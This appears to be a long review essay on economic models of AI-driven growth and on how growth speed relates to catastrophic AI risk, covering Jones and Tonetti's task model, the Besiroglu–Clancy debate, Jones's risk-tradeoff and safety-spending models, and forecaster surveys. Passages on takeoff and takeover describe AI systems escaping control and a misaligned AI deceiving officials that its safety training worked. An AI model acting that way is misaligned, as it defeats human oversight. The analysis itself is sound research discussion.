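The same formula implies that if machines take over a fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks every year, output grows at roughly *x*/(1 − σ). Suppose σ is 0.3. If *x* is 1.7%, which is close to what Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950, output grows about 2.4% a year and half of the remaining human tasks are automated every 40 years. Growth of 20% a year would need an *x* of about 13%, and half of the remaining human tasks would be automated roughly every five years.

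### When machines do the research

In the simple version, growth stops when automation stops. If machines also produced the ideas that improve machines, growth could instead speed up without limit. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and the forecasting organization Epoch, explained why in a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection*). If a country doubles its workers and its machines, it can build a second copy of every factory and double its output. But it has also doubled its researchers, and everyone can use their ideas at the same time, so output more than doubles.

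For most of history, he argued, this worked as a loop. More people had more ideas, those ideas made it possible to feed more people, and growth gradually accelerated. The loop stopped working in the 20th century because output could grow much faster than population could. (Birth rates also fell as countries got richer, so the loop broke well before population growth reached any biological limit.) AI that could replace workers and researchers would restore the loop, because an economy can build more computers whenever it has more output to spend.

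The strength of the loop matters a great deal. Suppose that every doubling of output also doubles the growth rate, starting from 2%. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second about 12, the third about 6, and all the later ones together take about 6 more. In the model, output becomes infinite after 50 years. No real economy will do that, so the result means that growth gets very fast until something outside the model, such as energy or land, stops it.

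The loop also has to overcome the growing difficulty of research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort over the same period to keep growth constant. Jones and Tonetti assume that the difficulty rises steeply, so that once the stock of ideas has doubled, it takes eight times as much research spending to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

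The other obstacle is any task that machines can't do. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's cost disease to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) and concluded that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. But if one essential task still needs people, output has a ceiling that depends on how much of that task they do.

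In the debate, Clancy gave a simple version of their argument. Suppose that inventing enough new technology for 2% growth requires a huge number of tasks, all of them necessary. If machines do half of these tasks instantly and the people who used to do them sit idle, invention goes no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If those people retrain and help with the other half, invention takes half the time. These two results match the two parts of the formula above when σ is near 0. He then supposed that each task needs 1% more hours every year because research is getting harder, and that machines take over 1% of the tasks every year. The freed workers exactly make up for the extra difficulty, and growth stays at 2%, much as it did through a century of automation.

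A task that always needs people would prevent infinite growth, but the economy could still get very rich before reaching the ceiling. If machines did 95% of tasks at no cost and σ were 0.3, output would rise about 72-fold. Spread over 20 years, that is 24% a year, which almost anyone would call explosive. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a dementia patient through a confused night or running a kindergarten classroom. Whether these tasks make up 5% of the economy or 50% would greatly affect growth long before the economy reached the ceiling.

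### Seventy years of automation, and two futures

Jones and Tonetti try to replace such assumed numbers with measured ones. No official statistics record how many tasks American businesses have already automated, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, how far businesses had automated each one. They call this step "heroic". In their estimates, the automated share for the private business sector as a whole rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

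They combined these shares with official data on output, labour and capital. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap is at least 9.5 points. People have hardly improved at all on these measures. To make this plausible, they imagine a college graduate today who has to write essays or invert matrices without a computer and does little better than a graduate in 1950.

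Most of the gain came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The two economists calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital together) in the private business sector would have grown at least 87% less.

They then run the model forward. Research spending improves the machines, and machines take over more tasks as they get cheaper. In one scenario, AI continues the past pattern of the whole business sector. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

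| | AI continues the past | The whole economy becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Very long run | About 19%, if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

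In the slow scenario, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been without acceleration. The paper also varies the share of tasks that machines can never do, using values the two economists chose for illustration. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes, and if 3% of tasks always need people, growth ends up near 0.5%, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. But in the slow scenario these paths look the same for the next 75 years, so it hardly matters to anyone alive now whether full automation is possible.

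The same two economists get growth close to what Cowen expects in one scenario and close to what Amodei expects in the other. The inputs that differ between the scenarios come from two parts of the same American data. The economists regard the scenarios as extremes and expect the truth to be a mix.

The slow scenario is sensitive to its assumptions. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machines and people in private business could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. The strength of the loop between research and output, which the paper calls Φ, is also close to a tipping point. If Φ is below 1, the loop weakens over time and growth settles at a steady rate, but if Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. The steady rate is Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth of 1%, so a Φ of 0.95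 gives 19% and a Φ of 0.90 gives 9%. Under the paper's rough formula for Φ, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.4 would push Φ above 1 even in the slow scenario, although the explosion would still be a long way off.

The numbers have also changed between versions. In February, an abstract that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put the gap between machines and people at five points or more, on a slightly different measure. The version described here is from March and includes a note that its numbers may change. By the time of Jones's May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the highest growth rate he marked in the fast scenario had risen from 9.6% to 13%.

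The economist Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that the paper will change any optimist's mind. Nothing in the model is specific to AI, he writes, and a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task at once, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks. The model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. It also leaves out digital workers, which a company could buy in any quantity and which might relieve the shortage of human labour that limits growth. Coey also asks why research should stay equally difficult if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work. He admits that it is far easier to suggest these extensions than to build them.

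Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, goes further in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and he thinks Jones's model would produce about that figure if he entered his own assumptions. The main one is that robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, whereas he reads the slow scenario as putting this in the 2040s or later. He argues that once machines do the physical work, σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering, because the remaining weak links are things like energy. He has less evidence about robots than about software. He relies on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and he claims that the pattern carries over to physical work, a claim for which most economists would want evidence.

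In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a February summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, Balsinde (2026) reports that they put explosive growth about 75 years away, and adds that humanity may therefore have time to deal with AI's existential risks. But Jones warns in his slides from May that harms can arrive quickly even while the benefits arrive slowly.

### Ten to twenty percent against sixty-five

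In their 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu agreed on the model but made different forecasts. Clancy, an economist who then worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Besiroglu both assumed AI that could do most or all of what people do, including running companies and designing experiments. Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy noted that a decade of growth at 20% a year would roughly match the growth of the previous 90 years. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance once such AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%.

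Besiroglu first pointed out that growth sped up enormously after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer countries. Clancy accepted these precedents as reasons to think explosive growth was possible. But people don't usually attribute any of them to a sudden influx of intelligence, and electricity, industrial chemistry and computers transformed daily life while American growth stayed near 2%.

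Clancy returned to this record throughout the debate. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, and in principle companies could have built as many of those machines as they liked. The displaced workers moved to other jobs, as the model predicts, and growth didn't accelerate. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines automated small pieces of production and often required expensive changes to everything around them, whereas AI that could do whatever a person can might take over many tasks at once and fit into existing ways of working.

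The record shows that automation at the old pace produces the old growth rate, but not what would happen at the much faster pace Besiroglu was predicting. His prediction therefore depends heavily on his claim that AI would fit in easily. Cowen's examples of university committees and slow regulators are reasons to doubt that claim.

Besiroglu expected a faster pace because computing power grows with investment and human ingenuity doesn't. He said the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade and had grown roughly 100-million-fold. (Doubling every six months for ten years gives only about a millionfold increase, but either number is huge.) Based on these trends, he expected there to be enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks at most a few decades after there was enough to automate the first 20%. Clancy remarked that the 100-million-fold increase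 so far hadn't sped up economic growth.

The task model gives a rough check on Besiroglu's timetable. If automation rises from 20% to 90% of tasks, the human share falls from 80% to 10%. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, output then rises about 19-fold. That would add about 10 percentage points to annual growth if it happened over 30 years, or 16 if it happened over 20. At that σ, even this very rapid automation falls somewhat short of Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, unless the automation comes faster or the research loop adds a good deal more growth.

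Besiroglu seems to have had a higher σ in mind. He said that automation could raise output tenfold to a hundredfold even if 25% of tasks could never be automated. In the simple formula, a tenfold rise requires a σ of about 0.4 and a hundredfold rise requires about 0.7. A σ of 0.3 limits the rise to about sevenfold. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour cover much of this range, so the evidence doesn't rule out either man's numbers.

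He also argued that bottlenecks attract people who can remove them. If AI makes office work cheap while factory work stays expensive, investors will fund factory automation. Clancy agreed, but said that this had always been true. Wages have risen for a century, which has raised the reward for replacing workers, and companies spend far more on research than they used to, yet growth hasn't accelerated. Besiroglu answered that bottlenecks may delay an explosion and then make it more sudden, because removing them releases the delayed gains all at once. The table above supports this. With σ at 0.3, going from 75% to 95% automation multiplies output tenfold, a larger multiple than the first 75% produced.

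In an earlier essay, Coey (2025) made a related point about σ itself. Baumol's example of work that never gets more productive was a string quartet, but recordings have since become a pretty good substitute for hearing one live. Inventors find ways to do without tasks as well as ways to automate them, so we shouldn't assume σ is fixed. Still, estimates of σ remain below 1 after a century of such inventions.

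Clancy himself attributed slow growth to "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots may lag behind software. A machine may have to learn a job at the speed of an apprentice if nobody has written down how to do it. Crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress in a clinical trial, and viewers have limited time for films. People go to live concerts even when they own recordings of better performances, and voters may insist on human judges. Car dealers, planning authorities, drug regulators and licensed professions can also slow growth. Some intelligence goes into contests that produce nothing, such as rival advertising campaigns, where better AI on both sides cancels out.

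Besiroglu answered several of these separately. He argued that a company with a thousand times as much brainpower could launch dozens of rocket designs at once, instead of waiting a year after one exploded to launch the next. It could also design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. If AI could raise output by orders of magnitude, people would have a powerful reason to change or evade rules that prevented this. Those rules would also be hard to enforce, because the cost of training a given system was falling by about 60% a year. A raw material could hold growth back only if it were vital, almost impossible to replace and almost impossible to produce in larger amounts, and he hadn't seen evidence that any of the usual candidates met all three conditions.

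Clancy thought the obstacles would add up, though he didn't claim that any single one would be enough. He also thought cost disease would shrink the industries without obstacles to a small part of GDP. He found the replies speculative. He said there was a path through the unknowns that led to explosive growth, but he suspected most paths led elsewhere. This may have been a little unfair, because his own list was speculative too. Neither of them could say how many obstacles would hold, or for how long.

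Near the end, Clancy connected his caution about models to his view of AI. He doesn't trust pure reasoning to predict a world far outside past experience. If intelligence isn't enough to make such predictions, he suggested, a much more intelligent machine may change the world more slowly than people expect. His caution resembles Crawford's refusal to put a probability on doom, but Clancy was willing to give a number and presented his doubts as a reason for a lower one.

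By the end, Besiroglu and Clancy were closer than their figures of 65% and 10% suggest. Besiroglu said anything between 25% and 75% struck a balance between the conflicting evidence, and the top of Clancy's range was 20%. Besiroglu mentioned AI misalignment only once, in passing, as a possible obstacle to growth. Three months later, he and a colleague, Erdil, published a longer review of the arguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Jones and Tonetti list it among the works in which explosive growth follows from automating both goods and ideas.

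### The inputs in dispute

One could object that these models assume what they ought to explain. If growth depends mostly on the pace of automation, and an economist chooses that pace, then the growth forecast largely restates the choice. The objection applies fully to the model of Aghion and colleagues, who set the path of automation in advance, and to Clancy's sketch, in which he picked a pace of 1% a year because it gives steady growth.

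Jones and Tonetti partly escape it. In their model, firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, and research determines when that happens. But they set the speed at which research improves machines by matching past data, and the data end between 2017 and 2023, so they include almost none of the recent progress in AI. Coey objects to this calibration because the last three to five years may have changed the numbers that the model treats as permanent. Besiroglu bases his pace of automation on trends in computing and on estimates of how much computation full automation would need, and he concedes that the evidence on this is "fairly weak". In each case, the most important input is a forecast from outside growth theory of what AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will use it.

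| Input | Lower growth | Higher growth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | About 1.7%, as since 1950 (Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario) | 7–10%, if automation goes from 20% to 90% in 20 to 30 years (Besiroglu) |
| σ between tasks | 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 0.4–0.7 (implied by Besiroglu) |
| Essential tasks that still need people | Many, for a long time (Clancy) | None that growth needs after about 2030 (Bayesian Investor) |
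| Strength of the research loop, Φ | 0.95 (Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario) | 2.06 (their fast scenario) |

The first row probably matters most. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 speeds up growth by about 40% at any given pace of automation, while the two sides' estimates of that pace differ by a factor of four to six. The pace depends on both capability speed and diffusion, so Cowen's doubts about diffusion are enough to make his estimate low.

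None of these inputs is a value judgment. Some do depend on what people value, since humans will keep performing and judging if concertgoers want a human pianist and voters want a human judge. But a forecaster can estimate what those people want without sharing their tastes. Someone who cares only about the present generation has no reason to choose a different σ from someone who cares about the next million years.

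## Models that link speed to danger

The growth models in the last section don't account for pandemics, coups or AI systems that escape human control. Anyone who is calm about AI catastrophe because they forecast 2.5% growth also needs to argue that whatever stops AI from speeding up the economy stops it from doing enormous harm.

### When slow growth would be reassuring

The best version of that argument is that taking over the world would probably require factories, chips, energy and robots, whether an AI system or a government using AI attempted it. Shortages of the same things hold back output when only software gets cheap. If a million brilliant AI engineers can't build power stations much faster, because permits and transformers still arrive at the old pace, they will also struggle to build an army.

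In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the growth of world output a good barometer for other effects of powerful AI, including large military advantages. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that AI good enough to produce 50% growth would exist for some years before AI good enough to produce 100%, so the most dangerous systems would arrive when the world was already strange and people were probably alarmed. On this view, ordinary growth today means those systems are still some way off.

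In the scenario Christiano called a slow take-off, the economy doubles in four years. That takes growth of about 19% a year, nearly twice the rate that Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely. So an AI researcher and an economist who both say they expect slow change may have in mind growth rates that differ by a factor of five or more.

Slow change also gives people time to correct mistakes. If one hospital discovers that its AI invents drug doses, other hospitals can avoid the problem. This works well for harms that start small and grow as more people use AI, but less well for a mistake that kills everybody the first time. Slow change is therefore reassuring only if smaller failures come first.

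Neither argument offers much reassurance about harm that a few people could do with a few machines. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) imagines a data centre full of Nobel-calibre AI biochemists that could invent a virus ten times deadlier and more virulent than smallpox. In slides on the same subject, Jones adds that such a virus might take three weeks to cause symptoms, and that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. The laboratory work may still be hard, but GDP forecasts don't measure that difficulty.

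The weak-link model also gives some reason to worry about catastrophe, because an economy that depends on its scarcest tasks is easy to break as well as hard to speed up. Speeding it up requires improving all the important tasks, but an attacker can break it by making only some of them fail. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and nobody can change jobs. If AI multiplies the output of half the tasks by ten, total output rises by 82%, whereas if an attack divides the output of the same half by ten, total output falls by 82%.

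### Ordinary growth until the end

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that faster growth could easily come too late to warn people of the danger from AI. He focuses on the date of the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce that danger. New AI capabilities could cause both that point and faster growth, each after a delay, but he sees no reason to expect the same capabilities to cause both or the two delays to match.

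He lists many ways the point of no return could come before growth accelerates. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but it might be worth the money as a political faction's secret strategist. Rival governments might keep their best systems off the market, so those systems would add little to GDP. Faster growth requires new products, new factories and victories over established companies, which can take longer than the two years Cortés took to conquer Mexico. A misaligned AI might not need to conquer anything, only to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that doubters were paranoid.

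Kokotajlo also points to the European empires. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until about 1850. A commenter objected that growth in the leading countries had already changed by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, and the later rate was very fast by earlier standards. Kokotajlo replied that the history supported his conclusion less than he had thought, but he still held it.

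Most of his list is possibilities he brainstormed, and he says the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. So he shows that GDP and danger need not rise together, but not how likely this is. He would rather judge the speed of a take-off by whether small AI failures give people warning, whether many different systems and developers exist, how worried the public is, and how strange the world has become. He thinks the share prices of AI companies are a better measure than GDP, though not a great one.

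In a 2021 exchange with Christiano and others, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. He thinks many forces pull output back towards its trend, but that an AI able to build its own molecular-scale machinery could escape those forces.

Yudkowsky's growth forecast looks much like Cowen's for every year before the catastrophe Yudkowsky expects. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone, while Cowen has never been convinced that it will, so their growth forecasts can't explain their disagreement. The speed of AI progress still might, because Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump in capabilities. His view is also very hard to test with economic data, because ten more years of 2% growth would match his forecast and roughly match Cowen's.

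Bottlenecks can even make things worse for someone counting on a warning. Christiano's scenario of an alarmed world depends on AI showing up in ordinary life first. If regulators and slow institutions keep AI out of hospitals, schools and offices, fewer people will see what it can do while laboratories keep improving it.

### Splitting the risk in two

We can split the probability of catastrophe into the chance that very capable AI arrives and the risk of catastrophe if it does, and then ask how much of a disagreement comes from each part. The example below uses two invented people and invented numbers.

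| | Worrier | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI arrives by the date | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Catastrophe, if it arrives | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Catastrophe by the date | 0.18 | 0.006 | 30 |

The worrier's estimate is 30 times the sceptic's because the worrier's probability of arrival is 3 times as high and the worrier's conditional risk is 10 times as high. If impressive benchmark results convinced the sceptic, like the worrier, that arrival was 90% likely, the sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.6% to 1.8%, still a tenth of the worrier's.

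In percentage points, how much of the gap timelines explain depends on which forecaster changes their view. The gap of 17.4 points shrinks only to 16.2 if the sceptic adopts the worrier's view of arrival, but to 5.4 if the worrier adopts the sceptic's. People who say that timelines explain most of the dispute and people who say they explain almost none of it could therefore both be right about these two forecasters. The ratio is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on which forecaster changes their view.

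A more serious complication is that beliefs about speed can also affect the conditional risk. Suppose both people agree that the risk is 22% if very capable AI arrives abruptly and 2% if it arrives gradually. The worrier is 90% sure that it will arrive abruptly and gets 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2. The sceptic is certain that it will arrive gradually and gets 0.02. These are the conditional risks in the table, but now the whole thirtyfold gap comes from beliefs about speed. The same two numbers could also arise if both people expect the same gradual arrival but disagree about whether engineers can make such a system obey them. To tell these cases apart, one has to ask people how their estimate would change if AI arrived faster or more slowly than they expect.

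Growth forecasts can mislead in a similar way. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that forecasts of AI's effect on GDP differ so much largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. The low forecasts they review consider only models about as capable as GPT-4. Such forecasts reflect an assumption about AGI's arrival, and the forecasters may never have considered the risk of catastrophe if it did arrive. This doesn't apply to Moll and Imas, who accept that capabilities are exploding, but it could apply to many of their colleagues.

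### Jones's gamble

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to do. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) works out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In Jones's simple model, a society decides how many years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow at a rate *g* and carries a risk δ that everyone dies. The society survives with probability e^(−δ*T*), and if it does, consumption per person stays forever at e^(*gT*) times its starting level. Jones sets *g* at 10%. He tries 1% and 2% a year for δ, numbers he calls "completely made up".

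It makes sense to keep running the AI as long as

*g* > δ × *v*(*c*), where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility, or well-being, a person gets from consuming *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from consuming slightly more. So *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, which is $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6 today.

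At a risk of 2% a year and a *v* of 6, the expected loss from one more year of AI is 2% × 6, or 12% of a year's consumption. The gain is only 10%, so the society should switch the AI off immediately. At a risk of 1%, the loss is 6%, so the society should keep the AI on for now. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. The society should switch the AI off when *v* reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

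How soon this happens depends on the shape of the utility function. Jones uses a standard one:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* makes life better than death. The curvature, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. For a risk of 1% a year, the two cases give very different results.

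| Curvature, γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, the society accepts a one-in-three chance of ending the human race. With γ at 2, it stops after less than five years. Utility then has a ceiling. If *c* is consumption and today's level counts as 1, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. An average American today gets 6, and a person with infinite wealth gets 7, which is only a sixth more, and few people would take a large risk of death for that gain.

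In Jones's more realistic version of the model, AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start, then permanently faster growth if people survive. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest one-off risk worth taking at each growth rate. The rows for 10% and infinite growth are his, and the others apply his formula to growth forecasts from this dispute.

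| Growth with AI | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (top of Cowen's guess) | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 4.5% (within Moll and Imas's baseline) | 15% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 10% (bottom of Amodei's range) | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% (Aschenbrenner) | 63% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the choice hardly depends on whether growth is 10%, 30% or infinite. It depends far more on the curvature, γ. At 10% growth, raising γ from just above 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 35% to 4.9%.

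In this model, slower growth makes AI less worth the risk. In the top row, people would be gambling their lives for an extra half a percentage point of growth. This is awkward for anyone who is relaxed about AI because they expect slow growth. Someone who expects 2.5% growth and still wants to go ahead must think the risk is very small, expect benefits that consumption doesn't capture, or believe that someone else will build the AI anyway. Cowen, for example, argues that AI will lower other existential risks and that China won't wait.

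### Longer lives and the weight of the future

The acceptable risk in Jones's model is much higher if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. With 10% growth and γ at 2, it rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption adds less and less as well-being approaches its ceiling, but a lower risk of dying from cancer is directly comparable with a higher risk of dying from AI. Growth then matters even less, since growth of only 2.5% would still justify a risk of about 26%.

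Jones's case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on medicine, at least when γ is 2 or more. Whether AI doubles lifespans depends on what it can do and how widely its treatments spread, so the slow drug approval that Cowen expects would reduce the benefit Jones uses to justify the risk.

Caring more about future people makes Jones's society more cautious if AI brings infinite wealth without lengthening lives, but less cautious if AI also halves the death rate. With γ at 2, lowering the discount rate far enough to give distant generations much more weight cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case. In the second, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives too. Jones gives a simple version in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling how long they live doubles the total amount of life, so someone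 who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50% risk of extinction to get it. Someone who cares mainly that humanity continues would reject this calculation.

Values therefore affect the decision through the curvature of utility, the discount rate and how people count future lives. Imagine two people who agree about AI's capabilities and diffusion, and who both expect 10% growth and a 10% one-off risk of extinction, with no change in lifespans. The one with nearly log utility should go ahead, since 10% is below the 35% maximum acceptable risk, but the one whose γ is 2 should refuse.

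Curvature (γ) partly reflects what people enjoy, and economists try to estimate it from behaviour. But income matters even if everyone has the same γ. In the simple model with γ at 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would keep the AI running at a risk of 2% a year, while the average American would switch it off. Some disagreement that looks philosophical could therefore come from differences in how much people already have.

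Jones acknowledges that his model leaves some things out. Society can't wait in the model until the AI is safer, which might well be better than accepting or refusing the gamble today. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and they would accept less risk than his tables allow.

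He also counts only deaths. If AI took permanent control and kept people rich, healthy and powerless, his formula would rate that outcome as a great success, but it is a catastrophe under the definition used here. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) makes a related objection to this kind of model. She argues that an objective made up only of consumption, total utility or survival leaves out agency, relationships, meaning and much else that makes a life good.

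### How much to spend

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

The best level of spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In his baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Spending this much for a reduction of a third of a percentage point is justified because the lives of everyone in the country are worth so much.

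| Change to the baseline | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5 |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In an article by his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), he calls the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

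Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the hypothetical sceptic from earlier, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.6%, would still have to support spending more than 8% of GDP a year on reducing that risk. This holds even if the sceptic doesn't care about future generations or expect AI soon. The thirtyfold disagreement therefore looks less important for policy, provided that spending can reduce the risk.

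That condition is the weakest part of the calculation. Jones has no data on how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk of extinction, and in a third of his simulations the best amount to spend is zero. On his approximation, the best amount is zero if the risk is below about 0.3%, or if the spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Someone could accept his figures for the risk and the value of life and still refuse to pay because they think the money would mostly buy bureaucracy. That is a factual belief about safety research and has nothing to do with the speed of AI.

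### Adopting slowly in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt AI when nobody knows whether it is dangerous. In their model, every industry can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the industries that adopted the new technology can't switch back, and they suffer damage proportional to how capable it has become.

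Waiting is valuable because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if one is, it would take 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Adoption should therefore start in the industries where AI could do the least damage, expand slowly to others, and speed up once people are fairly confident that no disaster is coming. Private companies adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

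Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. In their numerical example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, but almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it fails. It would also produce so much future output that a short delay would lose relatively little of it, while an irreversible disaster would lose a great deal. This result holds only when the damage would exceed the benefits. In industries where the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), didn't yet mention that the damage had to be large.

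This partly supports the people who find slow diffusion reassuring, because if Cowen is right about universities and regulators, the economy may adopt AI slowly without any policy. But the order in which industries adopt it also matters. A careful planner would hold back the industries with the most potential for harm, whereas the slowest adopters in Cowen's account are the worst-run ones. The disasters Acemoglu and Lensman consider also include disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, so their 20% isn't an estimate of extinction risk.

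The model makes two assumptions that affect what people can learn about the danger. First, they learn at the same rate however many industries use AI, so they lose no information by waiting to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that some early experiments could be worthwhile if people learn mainly by using AI. Second, the danger is present from the first day, so a year without disaster is evidence of safety. If the danger begins only when AI passes some threshold of ability, as Yudkowsky believes, years without disaster before that threshold are no evidence that later years will be safe.

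## Surveys of economists, AI experts and forecasters

All of these models depend on numbers that nobody can measure yet, such as how soon AI will match people at most work and how much that would raise output. A survey can show which numbers economists believe and whether people who build AI believe different ones, though it can't show which are right. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked both groups about capabilities and growth separately, so readers can see where the groups disagree. Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) that the results would remain the best available set of estimates for some time.

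### Who answered

Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Otto Kuusela works at the Forecasting Research Institute. Their team surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026.

- The 69 economists came mainly from lists of authors on AI, growth or technological change, conference speakers and staff of the top 100 economics institutions.
- The 27 AI industry professionals were researchers and engineers at companies that train leading models or at well-funded start-ups.
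- The 25 AI policy professionals worked at American think tanks and similar bodies.
- The 38 superforecasters had mostly finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a government-sponsored forecasting tournament.
- The 401 members of the public came from an online survey panel.

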